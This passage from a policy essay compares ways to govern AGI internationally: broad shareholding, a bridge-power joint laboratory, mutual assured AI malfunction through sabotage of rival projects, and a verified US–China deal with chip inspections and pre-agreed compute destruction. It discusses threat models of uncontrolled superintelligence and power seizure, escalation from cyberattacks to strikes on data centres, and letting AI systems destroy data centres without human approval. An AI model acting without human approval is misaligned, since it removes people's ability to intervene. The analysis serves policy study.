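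A government may be able to control AGI Corp without seizing it. The United States already directs much of what its defence contractors do through its purchases, security clearances and export rules, and it can restrict foreign investors' votes. It could treat AGI Corp the same way and let every shareholder keep their shares. Wealthy Americans might not object, because these restrictions could leave their dividends untouched. Bostrom's argument that elites would defend the company is therefore stronger against full nationalisation than against measures aimed only at foreigners.

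### The critics' case against shareholders

The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, at a valuation of $1 billion, because he did not want to contribute to existential risk. He objected in a reply to Bostrom's paper that OGI would give huge rewards to founders and early investors who, in his view, had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answered that society should be reluctant to confiscate money from people who followed the rules of their time. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percentage points on gains above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100 per cent.

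Another commenter worried about the profit motive, citing the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and warned that a superintelligence's builders might shape it to favour themselves over other shareholders. Bostrom replied that officials and heads of charities also abuse their positions. He argued that OGI has an advantage over a government project because the company and the host government would both have to approve a dangerous step.

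Giving both the company and the government a veto is safer than giving it to only one of them, provided they have different reasons for saying yes. A company afraid of its competitors and a government afraid of China could both approve the same reckless training run. Shareholders might not restrain them, because they can lose no more than they invested, while everyone else bears the rest of the harm from a catastrophe.

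If there were several AGI companies, wide ownership might reduce the pressure to race, because someone who owns all of them equally gains little when one overtakes another. Large investment funds already hold shares in most big American companies, and three of them control about a quarter of the votes in the S&P 500, according to figures Bostrom cites. Such investors might support an agreement to slow down. But founders and employees usually have most of their wealth in one company, and special share classes would give founders most of the votes.

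OGI would not by itself add a competitor to the AI race, since the companies already exist, but it could give them more money to compete. One commenter suggested that countries avoid this by buying shares only from existing investors, which gives the companies no new capital. OGI would also give foreign countries little leverage over the host government. They would have more if important data centres were on their own territory, because they could threaten to seize them, and they would not need to own shares to do so.

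### The bridge-power blueprint

In November 2025 a group that included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and members of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed that bridge powers build frontier AI together. Their paper, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), argues that these countries must otherwise choose between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier could copy their data, degrade the service or cut them off. If they use less AI to avoid this, they may fall behind economically and militarily.

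A partnership would have a few core facilities rather than one per member, so that enough researchers could work in one place. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff and receive rights to use the models in return. Governments would oversee the project but leave appointed managers free to act quickly. Abecassis and colleagues do not prescribe a voting rule or say whether the project should license its models to members, run them centrally or publish them.

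That last choice determines how much control members get. A government with its own copy of the weights and enough chips can keep using a model after a quarrel with its partners, which no shareholder in AGI Corp could do. More copies would also mean more places from which the weights could be stolen.

The blueprint puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries 79,000 between them. South Korea, India and other possible partners would add to the 79,000, but the gap is very large.

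The bridge powers look much stronger on talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. Abecassis and colleagues think good salaries and a mission to build responsible AI could bring many of them home. But the count includes people who left decades ago and now work for American companies, so it measures whom the partnership could try to recruit. Citation counts also reflect past research more than the engineering skill that a large training run requires.

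### Can the partners afford the frontier?

Abecassis and colleagues projected costs from two systems built by Elon Musk's company xAI. They assumed that the cost of training, $480 million for Grok 4, would multiply by 2.4 each year, and that the cost of the chip cluster, $3 billion for Grok 3, would multiply by 1.9 each year.

| Year | Projected cost of the leading training run | Projected cost of the leading cluster |
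|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The figures for training leave out researchers' pay, and a leading laboratory may carry out several large projects a year. AI companies rarely publish their costs, so the $1.1 billion figure for 2026 is an estimate and could easily be too low. The blueprint's notes cite Amodei's forecast of $5 billion to $10 billion per run by 2026.

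A group of rich countries could afford any of these sums. Europe's new joint laboratory, EFAI, will start with just over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That would pay for roughly one leading training run at the blueprint's 2026 price, but the laboratory opens in 2027, when the projected price is $2.8 billion.

Costs later in the decade are much harder to judge. If the blueprint's trend continued to 2030, a leading run would cost about $38 billion, which the bridge powers could still pay. MacAskill expects a cost of $1 trillion by then, which they almost certainly could not pay. Much of the disagreement about whether a partnership is feasible is about which forecast is closer.

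The blueprint also relied on Europe having five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. The European Commission opened bidding only on July 30, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). It now wants up to seven at a cost of about €30 billion, but only around €1 billion is committed, and the chips will come from America. If seven sites each had 100,000 chips equivalent to the H100, they would provide about 65 per cent of the compute that the United States had in October 2025.

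Spreading the money would make the problem worse. On the blueprint's projections, €30 billion could buy a leading cluster in 2028 if Europe spent it all at one site, but not if Europe split it equally among seven. Developers can link distant data centres for some training, but Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated compute still performs somewhat better.

They do not expect the partners to match American spending, so they want the project to bet on new algorithms and on reliability, which banks, hospitals and governments may value more than slightly higher benchmark scores. They point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier with less money.

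China's record is the best evidence for this argument. China had about a fifth of American compute on the blueprint's figures, yet its best open models trail by only a few months. But the G7 countries outside the United States had only a third of China's compute, and Anthropic attributes part of China's progress to smuggled chips and copying from American models. New algorithms may not provide a lasting advantage either. If the partnership found a better training method and it leaked, American companies could apply it to far more compute.

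The partners would also have to build better models than those they could download for free. Since open models trail the frontier by only months, a partnership a year behind would give its members worse AI than they could already get. Abecassis and colleagues reply that governments may stop companies from releasing powerful weights once the security risks grow. In that case even a model a year behind would be valuable, and the members would benefit from having started early. The partnership is therefore partly insurance against losing access to other countries' models.

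### An Airbus for AI

MacAskill listed an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats that allies could make to obtain better terms from Washington. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar as a business. In the late 1960s European governments saw that their separate aircraft makers were too small to compete with the Americans. France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, combined their efforts in Airbus, with public money and promises to buy the aircraft.

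An AI version of Airbus would bring together existing companies and public laboratories, such as Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Japan's RIKEN, in a "Public AI Company". They would share the most expensive stage of training and sell access through one service. Each country would then adapt the models to its own language and run them in its own data centres, much as national airlines operate aircraft that Airbus builds.

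Tan and colleagues propose starting with two to four laboratories. They estimate that ten people could produce a first version in three months, using existing open models and about $150,000 of computing time. This would test whether the laboratories could work together and whether anyone wanted the product, but it would provide little evidence of whether they could reach the frontier. Tan and colleagues rightly treat demand as a serious problem. Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent of the market even in France, while ChatGPT had about 80 per cent worldwide.

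Governments could provide some of the demand. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* recommends that middle powers make binding commitments to buy from one another, especially where security and control matter more than price. This would give a new supplier steady income, though it could also protect a bad supplier. Tan and colleagues want to avoid permanent national quotas for contributions and to plan for closing the company if it fails. Both would be hard for governments that had joined to create jobs at home.

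Latecomers also had more time to catch up in the aircraft industry than they would in AI. An airliner stays in service for decades, so Airbus could enter late and still find customers. It first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, about thirty years after its first model flew. An AI model can become outdated within months, and a company that needed thirty years to catch up might not do so until long after AGI exists.

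### Another racer, or a better bargaining position?

If the partnership reached the frontier, the United States and China would have another competitor, and any agreement to slow down would need one more signatory. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would raise standards elsewhere by attracting researchers who care about safety. That might happen, but a project that promised its members sovereignty through frontier AI would be under pressure to keep up and would find it difficult to stop for a year of testing.

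A successful partnership would also be a counterweight to the two superpowers. It could offer other countries an alternative supplier, and its members' different interests would make it harder for any one of them to withhold the technology. It would not be fully independent as long as it used American chips, because the United States could restrict supplies. But members such as the Netherlands and Japan could retaliate by withholding equipment that chip factories need.

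Even if the partnership never reached the frontier, it could be most useful as preparation for joining a larger project. Unlike the Europeans who negotiated over Intelsat, a bloc with a working laboratory could credibly threaten to continue alone if Washington refused it a proper veto in an Intelsat for AGI. It would also bring trained staff and data centres that it controlled.

Forethought attributes most of the benefit of an international project to its monopoly on AGI development and its limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. A separate bridge-power laboratory would help impose those limits but obstruct the monopoly, so its members would need to be willing to merge it into the larger project. They should decide on acceptable terms before building it, because a laboratory that employs thousands of people and carries national prestige will be hard to give up.

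## Can states deter one another from seeking AI dominance?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. It requires only that each state can damage the others' projects, whereas every arrangement described so far requires governments to sign, buy or build something together. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Hendrycks and colleagues in March 2025, proposed MAIM and named it after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. The other two parts of the strategy are keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

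### How MAIM would work

Suppose the United States starts a project that could produce superintelligence within months. If the Americans lose control of the system, it endangers both countries. If they keep control, they may be able to disarm China and dictate terms to it. China therefore has a reason to stop the project whichever outcome is more likely. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

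An American promise to use artificial superintelligence (ASI) peacefully would not help much, because the United States could break it as soon as the project succeeded. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a partial remedy in which the United States trains its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He suspects that Washington would not want to constrain itself that much.

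The argument assumes that success would put the United States far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) pointed out that this might not happen, because China could follow closely or steal the model weights. A reader defending MAIM replied that stealing the weights would itself be a kind of sabotage, since it would close the gap that made the project threatening.

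States would respond to a threatening project in stages, which strategists call an escalation ladder. They would begin with espionage, then move to covert interference with training runs, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. The last stage is hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the other government a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether they are enough.

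To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments tell one another in advance which actions would provoke which responses. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and opening them to some form of inspection, so that a rival could tell whether a site was being used to pursue superintelligence or to run chatbots.

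The oddest recommendation is that governments should avoid protecting their AI projects too well, because a rival might take heavy security as a sign that the owner was about to bid for dominance. This is hard to reconcile with the plan to keep model weights from terrorists, which requires strong security. A laboratory would need security that could stop terrorists but not a foreign intelligence service. That may be possible, since states have far more resources than terrorists, but AI that makes hacking easier would narrow the gap between them.

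### A prediction and a recommendation

Supporters of MAIM claim both that states already deter each other in this way, or soon will, and that they should. These two claims are easy to confuse.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists. Its abstract says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture", its executive summary says that states are approaching such a situation, and its introduction says that one could emerge. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed making the same case, predicts that MAIM will become the default. It also urges the United States to make its threats clear, which would be less necessary if deterrence were already working.

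There is better evidence that states could sabotage one another's AI projects than that they currently deter one another. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. But a government that is able to attack a project may not have decided whether it would, and its rival may not have noticed the threat. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly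 see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden, decisive defeat.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that all of them happen.

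His figures also imply about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, since the first two steps have a combined chance of 42 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can think sabotage fairly likely and still doubt that it would produce a stable peace.

According to Delaney, whether states should want MAIM depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would improve the chance of making superintelligence safe, and how a future shared with China compares with one the United States dominates. Someone who thinks safety is almost impossible without a long pause might accept some missile strikes to get one, but someone more hopeful about safety or more worried about nuclear war would not.

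### Retaliation and prevention

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, so it depends on weapons that can survive a first strike.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula. Let V be the value of a successful first strike, π the chance that it destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D the damage if it does not, and I the cost of making the attempt. The strike is worthwhile only if πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, which means V must be greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / π. Suppose that I is 10 and D is 1,000. V must then exceed about 122 if the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, and 9,100 if it has a 10 per cent chance. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore make peace more secure and make it safer for each side to wait.

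MAIM relies on the threat of preventive action, in which a state that feels threatened acts before its rival has the capability, because afterwards it may be too late. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that a country which builds AGI and keeps control of it will completely dominate its rival, leaving it unable to strike back. On that assumption, waiting is dangerous, whereas under nuclear deterrence both sides survive by waiting.

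Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation credible and MAIM lacks or may lack. For example, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, and radar can detect it in time. The victim knows who launched it, and both governments have understood for decades what would follow. None of this is yet true of an AI project making steady progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most such comparisons are irrelevant because MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so a state needs no weapons that can survive a first strike. MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker either, they argue, because a government that expects someone to wreck its project has a reason not to start it, even if it doesn't know who that would be. They prefer to compare MAIM to American action to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. MAIM's goal is also more modest than MAD's, they say, because it only has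 to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

Sabotage can deter even when the saboteur is anonymous. The comparison with Iran is of limited help, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Iran's case shows that a strong state will sometimes act against a weaker one's weapons programme, but the United States and China would each be attacking a nuclear power.

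### When a rival would strike

A simple calculation shows what a government would need to know. Suppose that it strikes if

(chance the project ends in dominance or disaster) × (chance sabotage works) × (loss avoided) > (chance of escalation) × (cost of war).

Suppose a government thinks that its rival's project has a 0.5 chance of ending in dominance or disaster, and that sabotage has a 0.6 chance of working. It puts the loss it would avoid at 100, the chance of escalation to war at 0.1 and the loss from war at 200. The expected loss avoided is 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30 and the expected loss from war is 0.1 × 200 = 20, so it sabotages the project. If it thinks the project has only a 0.2 chance of ending in dominance or disaster, the expected loss avoided falls to 12 and it waits.

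The two sides are equal when that chance is one in three. An intelligence agency that estimated it at 0.4 would therefore recommend an attack (24 against 20), while one that estimated it at 0.3 would recommend waiting (18 against 20). No existing method of assessing a foreign AI project is nearly that precise.

### What a rival can see

The most detailed treatment of this problem is *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. It describes two errors American analysts might make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, which could start a needless war. Or they might miss a new model design that let China reach superintelligence with the chips it already had, which could leave the United States at China's mercy.

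Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's cheaply developed R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some of them at several sites, so there are also many places to watch. Governments also have reason to hide their progress or spread false information about it.

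Spying also creates suspicion. An agent who can measure how good a model is may also be able to steal it, and the victim cannot easily tell which the agent intends. If each government believes the other will attack as soon as it detects a breakthrough, both may want to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, because two frightened governments would misread each other with or without MAIM. They think adopting MAIM would help, because states would want inspections and have the leverage to demand them.

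MIRI finds it circular to use threats to gain the ability to see when a rival crosses the line, because a state needs that ability to make a credible threat. The state could instead threaten targets that have no clear connection to dangerous AI, but this would amount to blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

A government can already find large data centres without anyone's permission, and it could use that knowledge to demand better access. But before it has that access, it is also most likely to mistake a cloud service for a weapons programme. Inspections would have to begin before either government was seriously worried, when neither would have much reason to threaten war to get them.

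### Where the line is

The main red line Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an "intelligence recursion", fully automated AI research that could start an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing such research.

Developers may approach that line so gradually that nobody can say when they cross it. Each new model does a little more of the research that people used to do, and no single step seems worth a war. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, a trend with no obvious starting date. It is also hard to draw the line around research alone, because a model that is better at ordinary programming will usually be better at building AI. Developers often find ways to improve a model's abilities after training it, so even they cannot be sure in advance what it will be able to do.

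The time between crossing the line and reaching superintelligence may also be very short. MIRI notes that some people think a recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines if those projections prove wrong.

Their broader reply is that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example. No rule specifies what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so.

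Vagueness does less harm in those cases because staying well away from the line requires little sacrifice. No company makes money by moving closer to causing a nationwide blackout in the United States. AI companies, however, move towards automated research in the course of ordinary business, and those that stop early lose ground to competitors. A vague threat might make them more careful, but they could also cross the line unintentionally and find out only when the sabotage began.

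### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from punishment, which harms the actor even if the action succeeds. Covert interference with a rival's AI project and attacks on its data centres are forms of denial. Strategists usually consider denial safer than punishment, but it works only if the attacker can be fairly sure of making the project fail.

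MIRI doubts that sabotage could stop a rival's AI development. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress, though more slowly. The MIRI essay reports that sabotage had not stopped AI development in any scenario its author had seen, though he had seen only a few.

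RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a related objection in an early commentary on MAIM. As Mazarr restates it, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that a threat to destroy a project may not discourage a government from starting it, because the government would end up without the project if it gave it up anyway, so it might as well try.

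Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily to protect its project, leaving less money for research. It might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as fully automated research. If it fortified its project and refused to talk, other countries would at least know what it intended.

A delay by itself is worth much less than a cancellation. In the illustrative calculation, if sabotage only postponed the danger and so avoided half the loss, the left side would fall from 30 to 15 and the government would not strike. A delay could be very valuable if both countries used it to work on safety or negotiate an agreement.

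An attack could also change who is ahead. American companies lead by a matter of months, so one that held them back for six months might put China in front. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) does not count MAIM as a form of racing, because each side slows the other and neither speeds up. That reasoning holds only if the attacker also restrains its own laboratories. The United States would struggle to believe that China had attacked for the sake of stability if Chinese developers kept working at full speed.

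### Whether the prize is worth the risk

The more power a government expects superintelligence to bring, the more risk it might accept to get there first.

Suppose a government values dominance at 1,000 and thinks it has a 0.2 chance of succeeding despite sabotage. If it would lose 100 by failing, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 100 = 120, so it goes ahead. To deter it, its rivals have to raise the loss from failure above 250. Destroying data centres may not be enough, in which case they would have to threaten something much worse. MIRI warns that this could turn MAIM from a relatively safe policy of denial into a much more dangerous one of punishment.

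The government's decision also depends on whether it expects to control what it builds. Suppose it thinks that half of all successful projects would escape their builders' control, and that this would harm it as much as dominance would benefit it. The expected gain and loss from success then cancel out, leaving only the harm from failure, so the attempt isn't worthwhile even without a threat of war. Convincing leaders that they might lose control of superintelligence could therefore deter them as much as threatening to attack their data centres.

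Most governments are more cautious than this arithmetic suggests. MIRI grants that leaders may give up a project that they think will probably fail, even if the possible reward is enormous. But a government that expects its rival to win may gamble out of fear because it sees no safe choice. Private companies make this harder to predict, since a government may let them press ahead for fear of interfering with its best chance of winning.

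The RAND researchers also noted that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it might be able to block the attack. The threat of sabotage would then give it a reason to hurry and to hide its work, which MAIM is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would make an all-out bid if it expected the response they describe. This is plausible for a government that has spent years watching its rivals and talking to them, but less so for one that believes it is within weeks of winning.

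### Whether attacks would stay limited

Some of the responses MAIM calls for are acts of war. Rehman and his colleagues feared that governments would watch one another with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and be ready to attack on ambiguous evidence.

The target could also try to deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 said the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might believe this and accept some risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war, or it might wrongly assume that the Americans were bluffing and attack. Data centres also support banks, hospitals and armed forces, so an attack meant to stop one training run could do far more harm than its planners expected.

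Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge that MAIM is aggressive. They argue that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that a state that sabotages the attempt is defending itself. They expect attitudes to change as governments learn what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Even if they are right about who would be to blame, whether a war starts depends on how the sabotaged state sees the attack, and a government whose data centres have been attacked is unlikely to accept that it provoked this by training a model.

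Better protection could remove the mild early stages that the ladder is supposed to provide. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missiles. In the illustrative calculation, a cyberattack at first gives 30 against 20. Suppose that a physical attack has a 0.9 chance of working but a 0.2 chance of escalating, which gives 45 against 40. The government prefers the cyberattack, because it comes out ahead by 10 instead of 5. If its rival then improves its security so that a cyberattack has only a 0.3 chance of working, the left side for a cyberattack falls to 15, below the 20 on the right, and only the physical attack is still worthwhile.

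### Making attack pointless instead

Some of MAIM's critics instead want AI projects to be as hard to destroy as possible. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the peace in the Cold War, when neither side could gain by striking first. To restore that condition, he wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also disperse and defend its data centres, keep up with the other's progress, improve its intelligence, and prepare its hospitals, power grids and other services to withstand AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller's resilience plan also draws on the Cold War, and Mueller co-wrote the RAND commentary on MAIM.

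Mazarr's plan depends on gradual progress. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, with long delays while people test discoveries and build factories. No country would then face a single moment when it had to attack or surrender. He acknowledges that governments might believe otherwise, and that their beliefs would matter as much as the facts.

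If he is right about the pace, his plan is safer than MAIM, because it does not require anyone to attack a nuclear power over an uncertain forecast. If progress is sudden, his plan could be worse. The country falling behind would face a fortified project that it could neither inspect nor disrupt by mild means. It would also have to rely on a promise of good behaviour from a rival that might soon be able to ignore it. The acceleration that Amodei reported in September is some evidence for a faster pace, but faster research may not change factories, weapons and armies as quickly.

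Fortification also appeals to people who want to win. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens and conceals its projects, threatens massive retaliation for any attack, and keeps open the possibility of winning. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. A Chinese observer would struggle to tell this strategy from Mazarr's, since both involve hardened data centres and differ mainly in what the Americans say they intend. Mazarr's proposal therefore needs inspections as much as MAIM does.

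### Deterrence under a common authority

States could also use threats to enforce rules they had agreed on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of stopping AI development, proposed a version of this in a 2023 article in TIME. Countries would sign a moratorium on frontier AI and be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it, even in a country that had not signed. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine a slower route, in which states begin with their own spies and cyber forces and gradually replace them with international verification.

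A treaty would allow states to draw the line much earlier. MIRI suggests limits on making advanced chips, or on gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. Both are far easier to inspect than automated research, and states would have more time to respond. But states would also give up some harmless and useful AI.

An international inspectorate could also reduce the danger of a mistaken attack. Under MAIM, China decides for itself whether an American project is a threat, and China may benefit from deciding that it is. An inspectorate with members from many countries would have less reason to exaggerate the threat, and governments not directly involved would trust its findings more.

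Enforcement is harder to share. If a nuclear power broke the rules, the other members would have to decide whether to attack it, and each might hope that another would do it. In 1946, Baruch proposed that no country be able to veto punishment. If the UN Security Council decided instead, the United States and China could each veto their own punishment. Cutting off the supply of chips, as MAGIC would, is safer than bombing, but it works less well against a country that makes its own chips.

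## Could a verified agreement replace both the race and the single project?

Governments could set up an inspectorate without also setting up a shared laboratory. Under a verified agreement, companies in several countries keep developing AI, but their governments accept limits on that work and let rivals check it. The agreement has to hold even when each side expects the other to cheat, so its designers focus mostly on inspection. They disagree about whether AI should keep improving while the agreement is in force.

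### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario by six researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that the race to superintelligence would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* sets out the course the researchers recommend, which they call Plan A. They assume that the American government makes good decisions throughout, while other governments cheat whenever they would benefit from it.

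In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Each country declares its compute, and all new training stops while they negotiate detailed rules. Training then resumes under "total research transparency", meaning that companies publish their algorithms and training code. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* gives the purpose as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". If one government dislikes a method used by a company in another country, the two governments can discuss it and perhaps ban it.

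*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* proposes keeping model weights secret. It warns that a hidden project could use published weights to start an intelligence explosion, and that terrorists could remove the safeguards and design biological weapons.

The two governments together raise a common limit on AI capability. By the mid-2030s the models match the best human experts. Developers then hold them at about that level for years while the models help work out how to make superintelligence safe. The ban on more capable models ends around 2040.

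Openness in Plan A is also meant to make companies less eager to race, since a company gains little from a better algorithm if its competitors can copy it at once. Newcomers with enough money for chips could build frontier models, which is how dozens of companies would catch up. But competitors could copy safety techniques too, so no company would profit from inventing a better one. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, proposes large subsidies for safety research, or temporary patents that let the inventors of safety techniques deploy more capable models.

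Plan A keeps AI moving forward because it expects the deal to fail eventually. One author estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If the danger were the same every year, that would be nearly 7 per cent annually, and the deal would have a one-in-four chance of lasting twenty years. Plan A favours using the available time over stopping everything and risking that the race resumes before anyone has made superintelligence safe.

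The plan gives much less detail on how the two countries would settle disagreements. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that it has no real decision procedures. If China wanted to ban a training method that most American companies relied on, publishing the method would let everyone examine it, but someone would still have to decide whether to ban it. Quotas would also cause conflict. In 2032 the scenario caps the United States at 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips, and *Plan A by AI 2040* expects such caps to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

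### Data centres that are easy to destroy

Compute keeps growing under Plan A, partly because developers can use it to run safer but less efficient kinds of AI. If the deal collapsed, the US and China could then race much faster than before it. To prevent this, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". New American data centres would go in Mongolia, next to China, and new Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal ended, China would move to seize the data centres in Mongolia, and the Americans would destroy their own chips before it got there. The reverse would happen in Canada. Each country would keep a smaller agreed stock of chips in "cold storage", so that the balance of power returned to roughly what it was before the deal.

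MAIM also relies on vulnerable data centres, but each government uses its own spies to judge whether a rival has gone too far, and may then attack sites on the rival's territory. Under Plan A, the governments agree in advance what they will leave exposed, and inspectors monitor what happens inside. Ideally, the owner destroys the chips itself, without any bombing. Plan A makes a mistaken attack less likely than MAIM does, but requires much more cooperation at the start.

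In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson examines what might go wrong with the plan. In Plan A's scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (365 / 5² days) and 14 hours in 2040 (365 / 5⁴ days). The inspectors would have to detect a violation, and the governments respond to it, within that time.

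Davidson worries most that a government would choose not to respond to cheating. If the United States cheated, China could enforce the deal only by accepting the loss of its own data centres as well. Both countries would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots to stop the cheater from rebuilding quickly, and by then those factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy. China would also become weaker relative to the United States. On the plan's figures, it would have more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much after both fell back on cold storage. The fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear attack could here discourage a government from punishing a cheat.

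As one remedy, he suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy before anyone could intervene.

Davidson's main alternative is to freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if needed, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips that already supported their economies. However, better software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does, and developers might have to use methods that are harder to monitor. Davidson leans towards starting with software but isn't sure it would be safer.

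Other countries might not accept the roles the plan gives them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia merely as convenient locations. The scenario offers them money, jobs and a share in the AI economy, but Canada would also have to host Chinese facilities that its closest ally was ready to seize. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also want something in return for their part of the chip supply chain.

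### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would start with chips and with large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter.

In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes three steps. The United States and China would first take joint control of new chips by placing inspectors in the few factories that make them. They would then use customer records and other evidence to find the chips that companies already own. Finally, they would move almost all of these chips to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect.

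Inspectors who know where a chip is would still need to tell whether it is being used for training or for inference, which is running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. One way is to restrict the connections between racks of chips. Racks that train a model together have to exchange large updates to its weights, but a rack that only answers questions mostly sends text. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, an update uses one byte for each, and inspectors limit every rack to 10 million bytes per second. Sending a single update would take 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours, while ordinary replies would still go through almost instantly. Developers have found ways to train with less communication, so this limit would probably not be enough by itself.

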